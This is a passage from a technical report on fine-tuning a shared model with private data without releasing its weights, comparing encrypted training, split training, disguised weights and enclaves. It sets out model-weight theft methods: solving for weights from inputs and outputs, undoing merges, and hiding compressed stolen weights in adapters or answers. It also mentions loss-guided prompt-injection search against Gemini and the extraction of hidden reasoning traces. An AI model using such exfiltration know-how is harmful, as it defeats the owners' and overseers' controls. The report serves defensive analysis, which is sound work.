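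Those gains can't account for a difference of thousands. The difference arises mainly because *PriFFT* trains and shares only the last small parts of the model, which turn its output into a label. The rest stays frozen, and every participant holds it in plaintext. *PriFFT* protects the new weights that training produces, but non-release requires protecting the original ones. The faster functions could still be useful in a system that shared the whole model.

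### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption needs no second server. A toy version shows how a server can multiply a number it can't read. The library's secret key is 7 and its message is 3. The library picks a random number, 45, and a small error, 2, and computes 45 × 7 + 3 × 100 + 2 = 617. The encrypted message is the pair (45, 617).

To multiply the message by a weight of 4, the server multiplies both numbers by 4 and returns (180, 2,468). The library computes 2,468 − 180 × 7 = 1,208, divides by 100 and rounds to get 12. The error has grown from 2 to 8, and if it passed 50, the rounding would give the wrong answer. Anyone could guess a key of 7, but real schemes use keys with thousands of digits, and the added error is what makes these schemes hard to break.

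Frery and colleagues at the cryptography company Zama built a LoRA training system on this principle. For each weight matrix W, the client encrypts the input x and the server returns an encrypted Wx. The client decrypts it, adds the adapter's correction BAx, applies whatever function comes next, such as softmax, and encrypts the result for the next matrix. The backward pass works the same way, and the adapter never leaves the client. The client handles the functions that are hard to compute on encrypted data, so the server only has to do matrix multiplication.

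Encrypted training is still very slow. Frery and colleagues measured 216 seconds per token on a laptop, based on a single training step that took 3,458 seconds for 16 tokens. At that rate, the reference job would take 68 years on the same laptop. They expect the time to fall in proportion to the number of servers, so a thousand laptops might finish in 25 days, and data-centre chips would be faster. The encrypted run closely matched an unencrypted one, though they compared the two for only five steps.

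This protocol would reveal a shared model's weights to the client, which is a bigger obstacle than its speed. Frery and colleagues designed it for public models. The server holds each weight matrix W in plaintext, and the client learns both the input x and the output Wx for every token. A client that chose its own input could send a one followed by zeros and get back the first column of W. A client that only trains on its newspapers could also recover W. In Frery and colleagues' one-billion-weight model, most matrices take inputs of 2,048 numbers and the widest take 8,192. Once the client has that many independent inputs and their outputs, it can solve for W with linear algebra, though it may need some extra tokens to average out the encryption's small errors. The reference job has 10 million tokens, over a thousand times as many as the client would need.

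Zama's *Encrypted fine-tuning*, a guide to its software, says that for large models more than 99% of the weights can remain on remote servers. The client then doesn't need to buy a large machine, but this doesn't keep the weights secret from the client.

### Keeping the intermediate results encrypted

The owner's weights would be safer if the client decrypted nothing until the end. *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme of this kind. The client, which alone has the key, encrypts its text once and sends it to the server. The server then runs the forward pass, measures the error, runs the backward pass and updates the adapter, all without decrypting.

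This comes close to what non-release requires. If the owner runs the server, it keeps its own weights in plaintext and can't read the text or the adapter. The beneficiary doesn't see Wx, but it does need the table of token vectors, as in *SecP-Tuning*. The owner could keep the table as well if the beneficiary sent each token as an encrypted list of zeros with a single 1. The server would then multiply that list by the table, which would add overhead.

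The server has to do every operation, including softmax, under encryption, and errors accumulate. After 12 multiplications in a row, it has to refresh the encrypted numbers, a slow operation called bootstrapping. One training step on 16 texts of 128 tokens took 651 seconds on an H200 GPU. The step needed 919 refreshes, which took 407 of those seconds. An earlier system by Rho and colleagues took 5,238 seconds when Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it on the same hardware.

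At 651 seconds per step, the reference job would take 37 days for a tiny model with two layers and about 14 million weights in total. For a model with eighty layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, a rough estimate is 190 years on one H200. This assumes that the time for matrix multiplication grows with the number of weights, and that the rest grows with the number of layers times their width. A thousand H200s might finish in ten weeks if the work divided perfectly. The estimate again leaves out the softmax over the vocabulary.

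The owner would also have to change the model first. Softmax is so slow under encryption that both systems replace it with a simpler function, and Zhang and colleagues had to train their model further to work with the replacement. Their small model lost little accuracy. The owner of a frontier model would have to make and test a second version just for encrypted adaptation, and an adapter trained on that version might not work on the original.

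In this design, the server also answers questions under encryption when the beneficiary uses the adapter. One forward pass takes 372 seconds for the 16 texts, or 23 seconds each, and a chatbot needs a forward pass for every token it writes. The beneficiary could decrypt the adapter and send it to an enclave that runs the model at normal speed, but the beneficiary would then be trusting the hardware it had used encryption to avoid.

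### How the methods compare

The table shows how long each method would take to process 10 million tokens at its measured speed. The first two rows give ranges because it is unclear whether an iteration covers one text or 16.

| Method | Can the data owner get the base weights? | What the researchers trained | Time for the reference job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning in MPC, measured in *SecP-Tuning* | No | All of a 355-million-weight model | 11 to 179 days |
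| *SecP-Tuning* | Only the token table | 50 vectors in front of the text | 16 to 249 days |
| Xie and colleagues | Yes, they are public | Adapters on 8 of 24 layers | 10 days |
| Frery and colleagues | Yes, by solving for them | Adapters on a one-billion-weight model | 68 years on a laptop |
| Zhang and colleagues | Only the token table | Adapters on a two-layer model | 37 days on one H200 |

The fastest method gets some of its speed from leaving the base weights public. Methods that hide the weights have only been tried on models hundreds or thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. Encrypted training improved eightfold in about a year and a half, but it would need many more gains of that size to match an enclave.

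If the communication that Xie and colleagues report counts data both sent and received, the transfer takes about 180 of the 283 seconds in a Yelp step. Even an infinitely fast link would then make MPC training less than three times faster, because the servers would still have to compute and wait for each other.

### Participants who cheat

All of these training methods assume that the participants are "semi-honest". A semi-honest server follows the protocol exactly but keeps everything it receives and tries to learn from it. This assumption is reasonable for a company with a contract and a reputation to protect, but less reasonable for a state that could gain a frontier model by breaking the protocol once.

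A cheating server in MPC can easily change a result. In the example at the start, server 2 ended with a share of 2. If it had used 7 instead, the product would have been 89 instead of 84, and server 1 would have had no way to notice. A beneficiary that ran one of the servers might use this to learn about the weights, for instance by altering the later layers so that the final prediction carried information about an earlier layer. In homomorphic encryption, the owner's server could train on a weaker model than it promised, or skip steps, and the client would see only encrypted numbers.

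One known defence against a cheating server is to attach a second shared number to each value, equal to the value times a secret key that neither server knows. A server that changes its share of the value can't make the matching change to the second number, so the other server detects the error. This adds work to every operation, and *SecP-Tuning* gives the much higher overhead as its reason for not defending against cheating. *FuseFSS* (2026), a paper on running language models in MPC, cites SHARK, a system that withstands cheating but only runs finished models and does not train them. *VeriLoRA* (2025) instead has whoever trains the adapter prove afterwards that they followed the agreed steps.

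None of this prevents collusion. Two key holders could pool their shares without violating the protocol or leaving a trace in it. Adding servers would make this harder but require more messages. Key holders could also run each server inside an enclave that releases shares only to the other servers. An attacker would then have to defeat the hardware at two sites to get the weights, instead of one as with an ordinary enclave, but training would still run at the speed of MPC.

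## Can a beneficiary train on its own machines with only part of the model?

Several research groups have explored giving the beneficiary a reduced version of the model, a few of its layers or a disguised copy of its weights to train on ordinary graphics processors. These methods are far faster than encrypted training, and the beneficiary doesn't have to send its text to the owner in readable form. But they give the beneficiary more of the model than an enclave or encryption would.

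### A stand-in for the middle layers

*Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) proposed sending the beneficiary a smaller model to train. The owner sends the two layers nearest the input and the two nearest the output unchanged, along with a stand-in for the middle layers, made by leaving out some of them at regular intervals. The beneficiary keeps the stand-in frozen, trains the four outer layers on its own text and returns them to the owner, who recombines them with the original middle layers.

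In the backward pass, the stand-in gives the first two layers only an approximate signal, which is good enough if it pushes them in roughly the right direction. For their smaller models, Xiao and colleagues improved the signal by training the stand-in to imitate the full middle section.

On eight sets of English questions, GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, averaged 41.9% without tuning, 49.9% with full fine-tuning and 48.3% with offsite-tuning. For OPT-1.3B, offsite-tuning came within 0.9 points of full fine-tuning. GPT2-XL had larger losses on some question sets. On WebQuestions, where the model has to produce an answer instead of choosing one, it scored 19.9% with offsite-tuning and 26.4% with full fine-tuning.

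Offsite-tuning GPT2-XL with LoRA was 6.5 times faster than full fine-tuning and used 5.6 times less memory. Much of that gain came from LoRA. Compared with LoRA on the whole model, offsite-tuning with LoRA was about three times faster and used 2.4 times less memory. The LoRA adapter had 410,000 trainable parameters and worked about as well as training the outer layers in full.

### How much of the model the owner gives away

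OPT-6.7B, one of the larger models Xiao and colleagues tested, has 32 layers. The beneficiary would receive the four outer layers and 18 of the 28 middle layers, all with their original weights. For BLOOM-7.1B, it would receive 16 of the 30 layers. Offsite-tuning therefore breaks the non-release rule for more than half of the layers in each model.

Xiao and colleagues instead judge secrecy by whether the tuned stand-in performs worse than the full model with the returned layers, so that the customer still needs the owner. They chose to drop layers partly because other ways of shrinking the model, such as storing its weights less precisely, produced stand-ins that performed too well. This test suits a company worried about losing a customer, but it is little help in judging whether a state that starts with more than half of the model could rebuild the rest. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge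 that they have not ruled out reconstruction of the full model from the released parts.

Later versions lose less accuracy. *ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much each layer matters by swapping sets of layers for small substitute networks and measuring the error. The beneficiary trains the most important layers, and substitutes replace the least important quarter of the layers. On OPT-1.3B, the final model matched full fine-tuning, at 49.9% accuracy.

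The method can also deliberately weaken the stand-in by compressing its attention matrices. Without compression, GPT2-XL's tuned stand-in scored 48.5% and the final model 50.1%, so a beneficiary would have had little reason to return its layers. Compression lowered the stand-in's score to 45.0% and the final model's to 49.3%.

*GradOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes the stand-in without any training. It removes the weights that matter least to the signal reaching the outer layers and keeps 60% to 70% of the middle section. On LLaMA-7B, the final model averaged 58.2%, the tuned stand-in 52.1% and the untuned full model 49.8%. The stand-in's lead over the untuned model comes entirely from WebQuestions, where the untuned model scored zero. On the other seven tests, the tuned stand-in averaged 55.3% and the untuned full model 56.9%, so the beneficiary would still own a model nearly as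 good as the one the owner was trying to protect.

The largest model in these three papers has 13 billion weights, and none of the papers measures the loss against full fine-tuning for a model above 1.6 billion. They also don't test whether a model can learn a language this way. The outer layers hold about 10% of the weights in these models, which would be enough room for the library's newspapers. It is less clear whether a stand-in missing a third of its weights would give a useful signal for Nynorsk grammar.

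Offsite-tuning also protects the text only during training. The adapted model runs on the owner's machines, where the owner can read every question.

### Splitting the layers between two computers

In split training, the owner keeps the middle layers and runs them itself, so the beneficiary needs no stand-in for them. The beneficiary's computer runs the first few layers on a piece of text and sends the resulting numbers to the owner. The owner's computer runs the middle layers and sends the results back. The beneficiary then runs the last layers and measures the error, and the gradients pass back through the layers in reverse order, again moving between the two computers. The arithmetic is the same as in ordinary training, so splitting by itself does not reduce accuracy.

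The traffic is manageable. For a model 8,192 numbers wide, each of the four crossings transfers 16 kilobytes per token, so the reference job would need about 655 gigabytes. A 1-gigabit-per-second link could carry that in an hour and a half.

The beneficiary gets the outer layers in plaintext and sees the middle section's inputs and outputs. It can't solve for the middle weights as it could in Frery and colleagues' system, where it saw the input and output of each matrix. But it could use what it sees to train a model that imitates the whole section.

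The owner never receives the text, but it can recover most of it from the numbers. It made the first layers, so it knows how they turn text into numbers and can train a program to turn the numbers back into text. *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) tests published attacks of this kind on OPT-6.7B and scores the recovered text from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the original. The attacks scored between 85 and 93 during unprotected split training.

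Shi and colleagues propose three protected designs, which they call GuardedTuning:

- Online GuardedTuning keeps the two-way exchange. Training penalises any close correspondence between the text and the numbers the beneficiary sends. This takes time to work, so each side also rounds off most of the numbers it sends, which blurs them from the start and reduces traffic.
- Gradfree GuardedTuning trains only the last layers. No gradients have to pass through the owner's computer, so an attacker has less to work with.
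- Offline GuardedTuning trains with a stand-in, as in offsite-tuning, but the beneficiary keeps the trained layers. When it uses the model, it sends the owner protected numbers instead of its questions.

The table gives the results for OPT-6.7B. Accuracy and recovery scores are averages over four sets of questions, and the traffic is for the largest set. The untuned model averaged 44.6%.

| Design | Layers handed over, of 32 | Accuracy | Text recovery in training | Text recovery in use | Traffic |
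|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected split training | 6 | 53.8% | 89 | 87 | 656 GB |
| Offsite-tuning | 20 | 52.4% | None | 100 | 22 GB |
| Online GuardedTuning | 6 | 52.8% | 40 | 32 | 173 GB |
| Gradfree GuardedTuning | 6 | 51.5% | 37 | 36 | 89 GB |
| Offline GuardedTuning | 20 | 51.9% | None | 30 | 17 GB |

The designs that keep the training text entirely private hand over 20 layers, and those that hand over only six expose part of the text. Shi and colleagues measure model secrecy only by counting layers, and they leave the risk from the stand-in to later work. They report an accuracy loss below 1.5% in almost all cases, but on OPT-1.3B the Gradfree design lost 2.1 to 4.3 points compared with unprotected split training.

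A recovery score of 40 is much better than 89, but it may still be too high. The Norwegian library's lawyers would have to decide whether sending such numbers amounts to passing on the newspapers. For a security agency, a few recovered names could do serious harm.

### Moving the split

The beneficiary doesn't need to hold layers at both ends of the model. In *PEMA* (Kim, Kim and Bak, 2023), the owner releases only the output layer, which turns the model's final list of numbers into a score for every possible next token. The beneficiary sends a prompt, and the owner runs the model and returns the final list of numbers for each token. The beneficiary then trains a few small matrices to turn those lists into the words it wants. When it uses the model, it blends the predictions from these matrices with the original model's predictions.

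In a translation task, the owner sees the sentence to be translated but not the beneficiary's preferred translation. That might suit a ministry with public inputs and confidential answers. It wouldn't help the library, which would have to send the newspapers as prompts. The small matrices also come after all the model's layers, so they can change which words the model outputs but not how it processes the text.

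*A Fast, Performant, Secure Distributed Training Framework for LLM* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts the split near the other end. In its version of ChatGLM-6B, each client holds the first 24 of 28 layers in plaintext, and the last four train inside an enclave on the server. The first 24 layers never change, so a client can run its text through them once and upload the encrypted results. Average accuracy on five medical datasets was 71.7%, compared with 69.5% for ordinary LoRA, which trained far fewer weights.

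This hides the text from the server's operator but gives the client six-sevenths of the layers. An owner that wanted to protect the model would have to put most of the layers in the enclave instead. Then the beneficiary might as well send its encrypted text to the enclave and hold no layers.

### Disguised weights

Another approach gives the beneficiary's graphics processor all the weights in altered form. Suppose a layer multiplies the inputs 3, 5 and 2 by the weights 4, 1 and 6 and adds the results, which gives 12 + 5 + 12 = 29. If a small enclave moves the last number in each list to the front, the graphics processor multiplies 2, 3 and 5 by 6, 4 and 1. The answer is still 29, but the weights are no longer in their true order. The enclave keeps that order secret, and the graphics processor does nearly all the arithmetic.

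*ObfuscaTune* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2025) mixes the numbers together instead of only reordering them. The enclave picks a random matrix R and gives the processor WR⁻¹ instead of W, and Rx instead of x. The processor multiplies them and gets the correct result, (WR⁻¹)(Rx) = Wx. Some steps between the multiplications, such as rescaling the numbers, don't work on mixed values, so the enclave does those itself.

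The choice of R matters because computers round their results. With arbitrary random matrices, the rounding errors grew from layer to layer until the model scored zero on WebQuestions. Frikha and colleagues solved this with matrices that rotate a list of numbers without stretching it.

In tests, rank-16 LoRA adapters were trained on GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The largest model averaged 58.3% on four sets of questions, compared with 58.6% without protection. About 5% of its weights stayed in the enclave, and the estimated share for a model with 405 billion weights is below 0.5%.

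Training took 1.5 times as long for the smallest model and 4.3 times as long for the largest. A second graphics processor stood in for the enclave in these tests, so the slowdown with a real one could be quite different. Running LoRA training entirely inside an enclave on recent Nvidia hardware adds less than 50% to the training time and leaves no weights outside the enclave.

Frikha and colleagues also assume a different attacker, a cloud company that runs the machine but is stopped by the enclave from submitting questions to the model. A beneficiary with the machine in its own building would know the training text and could submit as many questions as it liked, so their argument that nobody can work out the weights doesn't apply to it.

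### Training a small model from a disguised one

*DistilLock* (Mohanty, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does put the disguised model on the data owner's machine. It uses distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the predictions of a larger "teacher". The teacher's weights are in a secret order, and the method needs the enclave only at the start, to convert the text into numbers in the matching order. The enclave does 0.44% of the arithmetic for a teacher with three billion weights and 1.11% for one with 1.5 billion.

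In the largest test, Llama 3.1 8B served as the teacher for a student model with one billion weights, which then did better on two English reasoning tests. The beneficiary keeps the student in plaintext and can run it without the owner. But it doesn't get an adapter for the shared model, which remains unchanged. A library that wants a large model to write better Nynorsk would get a small model instead, and the library can already train open models with 27 billion weights.

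Mohanty and colleagues tested the disguise by training copies of the model from the disguised weights, using 1,000 examples per task. These copies did no better than models that started from random weights, while copies that started from the true weights were on average 1.69 times as accurate as the models that started from random weights. The test didn't include any attempt to undo the disguise, and they warn that more sophisticated attacks may weaken the protection.

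### Why owners should be wary of a disguise

Other researchers have repeatedly broken such disguises. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that lightweight schemes for hiding weights were insecure, and *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found a weakness in earlier schemes. Both papers proposed replacements. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (September 2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues found that both replacements shared a weakness with several other published schemes. They used this weakness to build working copies of protected models with up to 1.5 billion weights.

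Their attack assumes that the attacker also has the public model from which the owner made the secret one. A frontier model trained from scratch may have no such public relative, which would make the attack harder. Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise, but they tested it only against their existing attack and don't claim that it is secure in general.

Speed has been the other problem. According to Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SLIM*, earlier schemes were either slow, because they used the enclave so often, or fast but insecure. They report that their system is up to 13.8 times as fast as earlier schemes, with strong security. *Amulet* (2025) describes a method that uses the enclave only before and after each run and takes up to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model. The paper includes a mathematical proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals.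 Both systems only run finished models, and training would also require a protected backward pass.

A proof would be valuable here because the owner otherwise has to trust that nobody will break the disguise for as long as the model is worth stealing. A beneficiary can copy the disguised weights on the first day and wait for someone to publish an attack. Frikha and colleagues suggest changing the disguise every hour or so, but that doesn't protect copies the beneficiary has already made.

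Disguised weights might work better as a second barrier inside a protected graphics processor. An attacker who read its memory would find only the disguised weights, and would still have to break the disguise or attack the enclave that holds the secret.

### What each method gives away

In the table, the loss of accuracy is the average difference, in percentage points, from unprotected training in the same study. The size of the largest model is its number of weights. The losses for the offsite-tuning methods come only from models with up to 1.6 billion weights.

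| Method | What the beneficiary gets | Who else can see its data | Accuracy lost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsite-tuning (Xiao and colleagues) | Four real layers and a stand-in built from 36% to 64% of the rest | The owner, when the model is in use | 0.9 to 1.6 | 7.1 billion |
| *ScaleOT* | Real layers and a compressed stand-in | The owner, when the model is in use | 0 to 0.6 | 7 billion |
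| *GradOT* | Four real layers and a stand-in with 60% to 70% of the other weights | The owner, when the model is in use | 0.1 | 13 billion |
| Online GuardedTuning (Shi and colleagues) | Four to six real layers | The owner, in part | 0.5 to 1 | 6.7 billion |
| Gradfree GuardedTuning | Four to six real layers | The owner, in part | 2 to 3 | 6.7 billion |
| Offline GuardedTuning | Four to six real layers and a stand-in | The owner, in part, when the model is in use | 2 to 3 | 6.7 billion |
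| Split with an enclave (Huang and colleagues) | 24 of 28 layers | Nobody, if the enclave holds | None | 6 billion |
| ObfuscaTune (Frikha and colleagues) | All the large matrices in disguise, if it runs the machine | Nobody, if the enclave and disguise hold | Under 1 | 1.5 billion |
| DistilLock (Mohanty and colleagues) | The whole model in disguise and a small student in plaintext | Nobody | Not comparable, because it trains a separate model | 8 billion |

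## Can adaptation reveal the base weights or the beneficiary's data?

Every method of training the adapter must release some output for the beneficiary to gain anything. A state that uses the shared model without adapting it sees only the model's answers. Adaptation can also release the merged model, the adapter, the gradients and the loss values (the errors measured during training). Some of these could expose the base weights to the beneficiary, and others could expose the beneficiary's text to the owner or to other users.

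### Merged models

A merged model's weights are almost the same as the base model's. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) examined an image classifier in which the change from fine-tuning was hundreds of times smaller than the base weights. Horwitz and colleagues removed even that difference.

Horwitz and colleagues assume an attacker who holds the plaintext weights of several merged models, all made from the same base with LoRA. The attacker doesn't need the adapters, the training text or a machine able to run the model, and can work out the ranks by comparing the copies. They used 12 merged versions of Mistral-7B, an open language model with seven billion weights, and in a second test used eight versions from a later stage of training. Five versions each were enough to recover the base weights of an image generator and an image classifier.

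With 12 versions, the typical error per weight was about 6 billionths, compared with 50 millionths for a single merged version. With eight, it was about a hundred-billionth. These are averages on a logarithmic scale, so a few layers may have had larger errors. Still, rounding weights for ordinary 16-bit storage usually introduces much larger errors than these. The recovered models also gave answers very similar to the originals'. Recovery took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics processors.

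Twelve states that each held a merged copy could pool their copies to recover the shared model, and a thief who stole all twelve could do the same. One state could recover it alone if it had separate merged versions for a dozen ministries. A state that also holds its own adapter needs only one merged copy, because it can subtract the adapter from the merged weights.

Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence, and none seems to have appeared since. If an owner scrambled each copy with a secret matrix, this wouldn't satisfy non-release, because a scrambled copy that still runs is a working copy of the model. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* also describes an attack that undoes such scrambling by aligning the copy with the base weights, though a beneficiary wouldn't have those.

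A watermark could at least identify the source of a leak. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) took a tenth of a second to hide a 128-bit label in one layer, and could still read it after further training on 1.2 million tokens. They didn't test deliberate removal, and if states compared their copies, they might find the marks. Merged weights should therefore stay on the owner's servers or inside an enclave.

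### The adapter by itself

An adapter that honest software has trained on a large body of text reveals much less. W affects such an adapter only through each layer's input x and gradient g. The reference job sums the effects of 10 million tokens into 16 columns of B and 16 rows of A for each matrix, which mixes the individual values together. The attack on merged models doesn't work here because it needs copies that contain W. Nobody seems to have published a way to recover the base weights from adapters alone.

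Very small jobs might be an exception. If a beneficiary orders one training step on a single token, and the step uses the simplest training rule, which subtracts a multiple of the gradient, every column of B is a multiple of g. A second step would expose x in the same way. A beneficiary who ordered thousands of such jobs might collect enough intermediate values to set up equations for W, much as a client of Frery and colleagues' encrypted system could. Requiring a minimum amount of text per job would be an easy precaution.

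### How much could a dishonest program export?

The training program inside an enclave can read the base weights, so a malicious program could copy some of them into the adapter file. The file's size limits how many it can copy. For an 8,192-by-8,192 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 1/256 as many numbers as the matrix. If both use 16 bits per number, one adapter can hold at most 0.4% of the weights, and an attacker would need 256 jobs to export the whole model uncompressed.

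Compression reduces that number a lot. Brown and colleagues point out that a thief can compress a model too severely for normal use, because further training can repair it afterwards. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion weights, to 1.15 bits per weight and then trained it on a billion tokens. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. They call this 16-fold compression, though 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14.

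The evidence for larger models is weaker. At 1.52 bits per weight, Qwen2-7B's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though Brown and colleagues repaired it with only 50 million tokens. They suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for Llama 3 70B, but they based this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and didn't test the compressed model.

The attacker needs d/(2rc) jobs, rounded up, where d is the width of the matrix, r is the rank and c is the compression factor. The table uses a width of 8,192 and assumes that the stolen data fills the whole file.

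| Rank | Jobs needed without compression | With 14-fold compression | With 100-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 19 | 3 |
| 64 | 64 | 5 | 1 |
| 256 | 16 | 2 | 1 |

Raising the rank from 16 to 64 takes little extra computation, but it cuts the number of jobs an attacker needs to about a quarter. At rank 256, which worked best for learning program code in Biderman and colleagues' experiments, the limit offers almost no protection.

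A file full of stolen weights wouldn't work as an adapter, so a test inside the enclave would catch it. A more careful attacker could train a real adapter and hide the stolen weights in the last few bits of each number. If the stolen weights took up a quarter of the bits, the attacker would need four times as many jobs as if they filled the whole file.

Hiding weights in ordinary answers is much slower than hiding them in an adapter. For a model with 1.8 trillion weights, Brown and colleagues consider an attacker who has broken into the server and controls up to 200,000 user accounts. Each account receives ten pages of text a day, and a tenth of the bits carry hidden data. At that rate, stealing the uncompressed weights would take about 6,000 days. One rank-16 adapter, at 1/256 of the model's size, could carry as much hidden data as all those accounts would receive in 23 days.

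The best protection is for the enclave to run only the training program that both parties approved. The beneficiary should be able to supply text and choose a few settings, but not run its own code. A mistake in reviewing the program could still let malicious code through, so limits on what can leave the enclave are a useful second barrier.

The simplest way to limit how much information an adapter can carry out is to cap its rank. A small, separately reviewed program could also round each adapter to 4 bits per number before export, if the adapter still works after rounding. With rank-16 adapters and a base model compressed 14-fold, rounding would raise the number of fine-tuning jobs needed to export a copy of the model from 19 to 74. The limit on exported data has to cover all beneficiaries together for as long as the base model is worth stealing. Otherwise, ten states that each exported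 two unrounded adapters a year could assemble a compressed copy within a year.

An owner that considers exporting adapters too risky can keep them inside the enclave and give each beneficiary a reference number for its adapter, as Amazon does with some Nova models. This prevents misuse of exported adapters, but the beneficiary depends on someone else to store and run its adapter.

Answers would still leave the machine, and an attacker could hide weights in them. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) check answers by running the model again on a separate server with the same random seed. Hidden data changes which tokens the model picks, and the second run exposes the changes. On a model with 30 billion weights, this check cut the information an attacker could smuggle out to under 0.5%. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte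 model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

For an adapted model, the checking server would also need the adapter. The check also doesn't catch a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. A malicious training program might be able to produce one by storing pieces of the base weights in the adapter and training the adapted model to output them. The adapter's size would again limit how much it could store.

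### Loss values and gradients

A loss value measures how improbable a text is under the model. Someone who can submit any text for training and see its exact loss can therefore learn the probability the model assigns to any answer, which a chatbot normally doesn't show. With a learning rate close to zero, training barely changes the model, so the loss describes the base model.

*Fun-tuning* (2025) used the losses returned by Google's fine-tuning service to search for prompt injections against Gemini 1.5 Flash. Prompt injections are texts that trick a model into following an attacker's instructions. The losses could guide other automated attacks too.

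Exact probabilities can also expose some weights. Brown and colleagues cite 2024 work by Carlini and others that used a model's public interface to recover its exact final layer, which scores each possible token. Given enough sets of scores, an attacker can recover the layer with linear algebra. In a 175-billion-weight model with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this layer would hold about 0.5% of the weights. A fine-tuning service that returned exact losses might supply scores that the ordinary interface hides.

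A beneficiary needs loss values to see whether training is working, but it doesn't need one for every example. The program could release a rounded average loss after each pass through the data, along with average scores on a test set large enough that they reveal little about any one answer.

Gradients are riskier for both sides. Each step's gradient contains as many numbers as the adapter, so a rank-16 job with 1,000 steps would release about four times as many numbers as W contains. A gradient from a single token reveals x, because every row of the gradient for A is a multiple of xᵀ. The owner could then recover the text from x, as in split training.

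Training normally adds together the gradients from many tokens, which makes it harder to recover data from them. But *MineGrad* (2026) recovered sensitive fine-tuning data from LoRA gradients by tampering with the base model and the adapter before training. The owner of a shared model supplies the base model, so it would be in a good position to carry out this attack. If training runs in an enclave, neither party needs to see the gradients, and the program should delete them after each step.

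### Copying the model through its answers

No export limit stops a beneficiary from distilling the shared model by training another model on its answers. The new model has different weights, so a rule against releasing the original weights doesn't forbid it, but it may have many of the abilities the owner wanted to control.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax collected over 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

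In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a broader account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic and the agencies both have an interest in portraying Chinese progress as copying. Brown and colleagues, citing earlier research, say distilled models usually perform significantly worse than the originals.

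Model owners report rapid progress against distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI has concentrated on reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model produces before it answers. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who got models to reproduce this hidden reasoning without breaking into stored data. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

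Hiding the exact reasoning traces may not help for long. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's student models learned coding and defensive security better from exact traces than from summaries, even after light reinforcement learning. By contrast, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expanded closed models' summaries into full traces and found that, after reinforcement learning, students trained on these did about as well as students trained on real traces. The results may differ because the studies used different amounts of reinforcement learning or different tasks. The students in the second study had at most three billion weights, and their teachers were not the companies' best models.

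### Does adaptation make copying easier?

A beneficiary can already distil a model if it is allowed to ask enough questions. *DistillGuard* (2026) notes that a provider cannot distinguish a single distillation query from a legitimate one. Anthropic looks for patterns, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts. That works less well against a government that has legitimate accounts and many users. Ten thousand officials each asking ten questions per working day would reach 16 million exchanges in 160 working days without copying anything.

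Adaptation could still help someone copy the model. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) lists token probabilities and reasoning traces as outputs that make copying easier, and loss values can reveal those probabilities. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a defence that depends partly on how OpenAI trains its models, and an adapter could weaken the effect of that training. For example, a beneficiary could train on thousands of answers with their reasoning written out so that the adapted model includes its reasoning in every answer, which a lawyer might also want for honest reasons.

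An owner could test each adapted model for leaked reasoning, apply the same output filters it uses on the base model, and limit the number of queries. The same paper recommends judging a defence by how many queries an attacker can make and how many different prompts the attacker has, and an agreement could set its limits in those terms. These measures would reduce the extra risk from adaptation, but the risk from ordinary use would remain.

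### What an adapter reveals about a state's text

An adapter is too small to hold a large model, but by the earlier storage estimate, even a rank-16 adapter could easily hold the reference job's text. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves that a training method cannot reveal which dataset it used if there are more possible datasets than possible results. This could protect data when training has only a few possible results, but an adapter has far too many possible values for the proof to help.

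Even the size of the numbers in an adapter can reveal how much data was used to train it. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) estimated how many pictures someone had used to adapt an image generator. Smaller sets tended to produce larger changes to the weights. When the sets had between one and six pictures, the method found the exact number 69% of the time, and its average error was 0.36 pictures. When the possible sizes were 1, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000, it was right 92% of the time.

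The attacker has to train comparison adapters on the same base model, which the owner could easily do. Salama and colleagues didn't test language models, and their adapters all used the same training settings within each test. The size of the Norwegian library's dataset isn't secret, but a security agency might not want others to know how many messages it had intercepted.

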